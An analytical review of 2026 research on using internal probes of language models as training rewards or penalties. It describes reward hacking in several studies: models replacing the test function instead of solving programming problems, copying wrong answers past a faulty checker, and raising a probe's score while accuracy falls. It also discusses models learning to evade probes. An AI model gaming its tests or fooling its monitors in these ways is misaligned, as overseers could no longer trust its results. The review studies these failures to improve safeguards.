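Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied language models that complete tasks over several turns, for example by calling a tool, reading its output and deciding what to do next. They suspected that probes on hidden states measure whether a turn agrees with the earlier turns rather than whether it is correct. The two usually coincide if the earlier turns are right, but they can differ after a mistake. Suppose a booking tool returns a price of £210 a night and the model records it as £120. Calculating the cost of three nights at £120 would agree with that record but be wrong, while going back to the correct price would contradict it.

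To isolate the effect of earlier turns, Kim and colleagues built matched pairs from two collections of tool-use tasks, GTA and ToolBench. In the clean version of each pair, all earlier turns are correct. For the corrupted version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier turn to include a plausible error, such as a misread tool output or a badly chosen tool. The final turn, which the probe evaluates, is the same in both versions, so if a probe does worse on the corrupted versions, the earlier turns must be responsible.

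Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using clean examples. The AUROC of the hidden-state probes dropped sharply on corrupted examples. An attention probe had a lower AUROC than the hidden-state probes on clean examples, but its AUROC dropped less when the earlier turns contained an error.

They then built a diagnostic set in which agreement with the earlier turns conflicts with correctness. Some of its final turns fluently continue an earlier mistake, and others correct it. A probe that measures correctness should rank the corrections higher, giving an AUROC above 0.5, while one that measures agreement should rank them lower. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below 0.5, and the attention probe scored well above it. A reward based on a hidden-state probe like these would penalise a model for correcting its own error.

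This interpretation is plausible, but the paper describes the diagnostic set inconsistently. According to the main text, every example has a corrupted history, but according to the appendix, only the correct turns follow corrupted histories, while the wrong turns follow clean ones. If the appendix is right, a probe could score below 0.5 just by giving lower scores after any corrupted history, regardless of whether the final turn is correct.

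The corrupted histories are also somewhat artificial. GPT-4o-mini changed only one turn, so a faulty tool call may be followed by the output of the original, correct call. In real use, a mistake would affect the turns after it.

None of this is strict aliasing, because a text-based reward model that receives the whole conversation could notice the misread price.

### PAIR's correction

PAIR combines the two kinds of probe in two stages.

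1. A logistic regression converts the hidden state of the turn's last token into a score between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues then freeze this probe.
2. Another logistic regression takes that score together with four attention statistics for every head in every layer: the largest weight, the spread of the weights, the share on earlier turns and the share on the current turn. It learns to predict correctness from both clean and corrupted examples.

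Stage 2 is a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights. The hidden-state score therefore counts just as much after a corrupted history as after a clean one, although Kim and colleagues describe stage 2 as correcting the score only after a corrupted history. The attention statistics can raise or lower the total, but if two possible turns have the same attention statistics, PAIR ranks them by the hidden-state score, even when that score puts them in the wrong order.

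| Input | AUROC on GTA | AUROC on ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.897 | 0.765 |
| Average hidden state of the turn | 0.885 | 0.737 |
| Attention statistics from all layers | 0.903 | 0.777 |
| PAIR | 0.910 | 0.813 |

PAIR's GTA figure comes from a separate comparison of attention statistics, in which its ToolBench figure was 0.824. Its improvement on GTA is negligible, since a probe on hidden states from the last four layers reached 0.908. PAIR's advantage is clearer on ToolBench, which has longer conversations. When the error was at least seven turns back, the hidden-state probes' accuracy fell to between 60 and 68 per cent, while PAIR's stayed near 80 per cent. PAIR also worked on unfamiliar kinds of error, as leaving one of the four kinds out of its training lowered its AUROC on that kind by at most 0.025.

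### Training with PAIR

Kim and colleagues used PAIR's score to reward each turn while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They found that rollouts for the same task tended to get similar scores, which left little difference for GRPO to learn from. They therefore adjusted each turn's score, s, according to how it compared with the earlier turns:

reward = σ(logit(s) + 5 × (s − average score of earlier turns))

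Here logit converts a probability to log-odds, and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. A turn that scores 0.7 gets a reward of 0.86 if the previous turns averaged 0.5, but 0.70 if they averaged 0.7.

| Reward | Success on GTA (%) | Success on ToolBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Attention statistics from all layers | 22.2 | 36.1 |
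| GPT-4o-mini rates each turn | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR's score without the adjustment | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| PAIR's score with the adjustment | 24.9 | 45.0 |

The full PAIR method did best on both tests, but without the adjustment it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini, a judge that reads only text. Kim and colleagues did not report applying the same adjustment to the judge's ratings or the other probes. With three training runs per method, PAIR's lead over the outcome reward is 1.6 times its standard error on GTA and 2.5 times on ToolBench. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini is at most 1.4 times its standard error. PAIR's practical advantage is its speed, at about 0.2 milliseconds per turn compared with 500 for the judge.

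A high AUROC did not guarantee that a score was useful for training. The probe on the last token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.897 on GTA, but the model trained with it had the lowest success rate of all 16 methods. On ToolBench, the attention probe had a higher AUROC than the hidden-state probe but produced a worse model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because results varied considerably between runs.

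PAIR was also sensitive to the learning rate. At higher rates, rewards reached their limits within 100 steps, reward differences within groups disappeared, and success on the tasks fell sharply. Kim and colleagues chose a low rate so that the model wouldn't learn to fool the probe within the 500 training steps.

They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best one for their main results. In nine runs with different settings, the last checkpoint was never the best, and in three of those runs the best was the first, at step 50. Picking the best of ten checkpoints by test score inflates the results, especially on GTA, where only 53 tasks counted towards the score. It also means the main results don't show whether performance was declining by the end, which would be a warning that the probe was becoming unreliable.

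### A reward model that follows the policy

A fixed reward model can become less accurate during training because the policy starts to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) addresses this with R2M, which gives a text-based reward model access to the policy's current hidden states. R2M is designed for chat and summarisation, which have no answer key.

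The reward model is a language model that normally converts its final vector for a response into a score. R2M adds an attention module that lets this vector draw on the policy's last-layer hidden states for every token. The score depends entirely on the original vector at the start of training, and the hidden states gradually gain influence.

After each policy update, Huang and colleagues also update the attention module and the final scoring layer. They train the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring responses in each group over the lowest-scoring ones, without new human labels. The reward model therefore learns from its own judgments, which can make its preferences more consistent but provides no independent evidence that they are right.

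An additional loss is meant to widen the gaps between scores when the responses in a group become too similar. But its formula first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so doubling every gap would leave the loss unchanged. The loss instead encourages one response to score well above the others.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares the model's responses with a reference model's.

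| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed, text only | 28.4 |
| Scoring layer updated, text only | 31.0 |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

R2M gained 6.1 points over the fixed reward model, but updating the scoring layer alone gained 2.6. The remaining 3.5 points could come from the policy's hidden states or from the extra attention module. The noise result shows that R2M used the hidden states, but noise is a weak control because it also damages the score. A better control would connect the same module to the reward model's own hidden states for every token, which depend only on the text. If R2M still did better, the policy's states would be providing information that this reward model could not easily extract from the text.

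On summarisation, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent, whereas updating only the scoring layer lowered it to 66.9 per cent. In these experiments, R2M also became more accurate on held-out preference labels as the policy changed, rising from 69.2 per cent before its updates to 78.6 per cent afterwards. The original reward model's accuracy was 72.3 per cent. R2M's improvement is encouraging because the labels did not come from its own scores.

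### Probes that read a frozen model

Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards to reduce false statements in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking these answers normally takes a stronger language model with access to web search. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample, then trained probes on Gemma's internal states to predict Gemini's verdicts.

1. One pair of probes locates factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false.
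2. For each flagged claim, the model in training decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction.
4. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance from the original Gemma.

During training, the probes in step 3 read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response, rather than those of the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues did this because a model trained against a probe on its own states might learn to evade the probe. The ratings in step 4 are a further safeguard, meant to keep the responses natural.

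Because the frozen copy's weights never change, the probe's score is in effect a textual reward and does not fix strict aliasing. The advantage is that the model in training can raise its score only by changing what it writes, not how it represents the same text.

False statements fell by 58 per cent when the system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, but training accounted for only part of this. The trained model made 10 per cent fewer false statements without help from the probes. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answer contributed 35 percentage points, apparently because they made the rest of the answer more cautious. The corrections and retractions themselves contributed the other 13. The untrained Gemma made roughly 30 per cent fewer false statements with the same probes and with corrections inserted in its answers.

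The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Using the reward probes to choose corrections also worked about as well with the trained model's internal states as with the frozen copy's. This comparison used only one training run, but it suggests that 360 steps of training had not made the probes unreliable.

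Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and also evaluated the results, so the evaluation could miss errors that the probes had learned from those labels. Prasad and colleagues manually audited some of Gemini's verdicts to reduce this risk. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

In a test without training, using the probes to select among 256 attempts gave results nearly 15 percentage points better than using Gemma's own written ratings. The probes had learned from Gemini's labels, but Gemma had received no training as a judge, so the gap doesn't show that the text lacked the necessary information.

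### Penalising signs of a shortcut

An internal score can also be used as a penalty. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their programs. Both models eventually learned to replace the tests instead of solving the problems, especially when the problems were too hard for honest attempts to earn much reward.

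To detect this behaviour, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence expresses an intention to take an illegitimate shortcut and the other an honest approach. They subtracted the hidden states for the honest sentences from those for the shortcut sentences and averaged the differences across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction". A rollout's shortcut score measures how far its hidden state lies along this direction. Rollouts that replaced the tests tended to have higher scores.

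Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. In the more successful version of the method, rollouts with a positive z have their reward changed before GRPO computes the advantages:

new reward = reward × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

A rollout that compiles and passes the tests gets a reward of 3.5. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, that reward falls to 0.94 with α = 1 and to −1.62 with α = 2, the value Wu and Tang chose. This may explain why α = 1 had little effect. With α = 2, even a rollout barely above average ends up with a reward near zero, whether or not it cheated.

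| Model | Training | Replaced the tests (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Could replace tests, no penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Could replace tests, penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | Could not replace tests | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could replace tests, no penalty | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could replace tests, penalty | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could not replace tests | 1.9 | 6.8 |

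The penalty prevented most of the cheating and restored much of the lost ability, but removing permission to change the tests worked better on both measures. When the models had no such permission during training, adding the penalty hardly changed how many problems they solved. This is somewhat surprising, because the penalty can take away the reward for an honest solution.

Wu and Tang's description of their method appears to contain a mistake. They write that they take the shortcut score from the prompt's last token. All the rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would all have the same score and the penalty would never apply. In the experiments, they presumably used a token from the response.

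Wu and Tang also found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. They did not report the same check for models trained with the penalty, where the pressure on the direction would be greatest.

A simpler check could have done the same job here, because a rollout that replaces the tests does so in its text. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a 0.5B model learned to copy a wrong answer from the prompt because a faulty checker accepted it. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt caught every case. When the checker also required written steps, the model went back to solving the problems honestly, so there was no hidden cheating for the probe to find. The experiment covered only one small model and one task, but it suggests that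 probes add little when the cheating is visible in the output.

### A good probe that failed as a reward

The clearest warning comes from a Stanford student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an equation that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can check each equation exactly. After the model was trained with this check as the reward, a linear probe on its hidden state at the end of its thinking predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.982.

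Using the probe to choose among 16 finished solutions raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward and continued training for 100 steps. The average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct first answers fell from 55.0 to 23.6 per cent. In a run that started from an earlier version of the model, before any reinforcement learning, the share fell from 29.0 to 7.3 per cent.

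The probe had learned to recognise features of writing that often accompanied correct answers but did not make them correct. Training strengthened those features instead of the arithmetic. Across rollouts, the correlation between the features and correctness was 0.32 under the ordinary reward and 0.03 after training on the probe. An AUROC measures a probe's accuracy only on the kind of solutions it was tested on, and optimisation changes the solutions.

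In the first run, the probe's score and true accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps and then diverged, so a short trial could have made the reward look safe.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model, but the evidence is weak. Before training on the probe, adding this direction to the hidden states affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After training, it gave an accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random direction at one strength. The test used only 97 partial solutions, so this difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, and at double the strength the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

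Unlike Prasad and colleagues, Yeung and Ramaswamy loaded the latest version of the policy into the probe's model each round, so the hidden states used to compute the reward changed during training. Freezing the model might have helped, but it probably would not have prevented the failure, because the misleading features were in the text. The two projects also used different tasks, model sizes and safeguards, so comparing them doesn't show how much freezing matters.

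### Limiting the probe's influence

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested two designs that kept the answer check in the reward, and training did not collapse with either. One multiplied the check's reward by the probe's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however highly the probe scored it. First-answer accuracy with this design was 61.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the answer check alone. The other design sampled eight rollouts per question, kept the four that the probe scored highest, and rewarded them with the answer check. Its accuracy was 59.8 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant when the analysis counted only one rollout per problem.

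Yeung and Ramaswamy also proposed using the probe only as a baseline, so that RLOO subtracts the other rollouts' average probe score instead of their average reward. Each rollout's own reward still comes from the answer check, so on average the update points in the same direction as before. They wrote the code but did not compare the design with ordinary training, so only the mathematical argument supports its safety.

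All three designs need an answer check, so they don't help with tasks that lack one. They also protect accuracy better than they protect the quality of reasoning. Suppose training on Alice's question used the multiplied reward, and the probe gave the sound solutions 0.6 and the flawed positives 0.9. Training would favour the flawed positives over the sound solutions, but a test of accuracy might not reveal this because every correct answer would still earn more than every wrong one.

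APRM has a similar safeguard and a similar weakness. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, with β = 0.3, a wrong answer would have a positive advantage only if its APRM score were more than 4.3 above the group's mean. The answer check therefore outweighs the APRM score unless APRM's scores become very large. But among correct answers, only the APRM score separates sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. If APRM scores that reasoning wrongly, its periodic retraining can't be relied on to correct the mistake.
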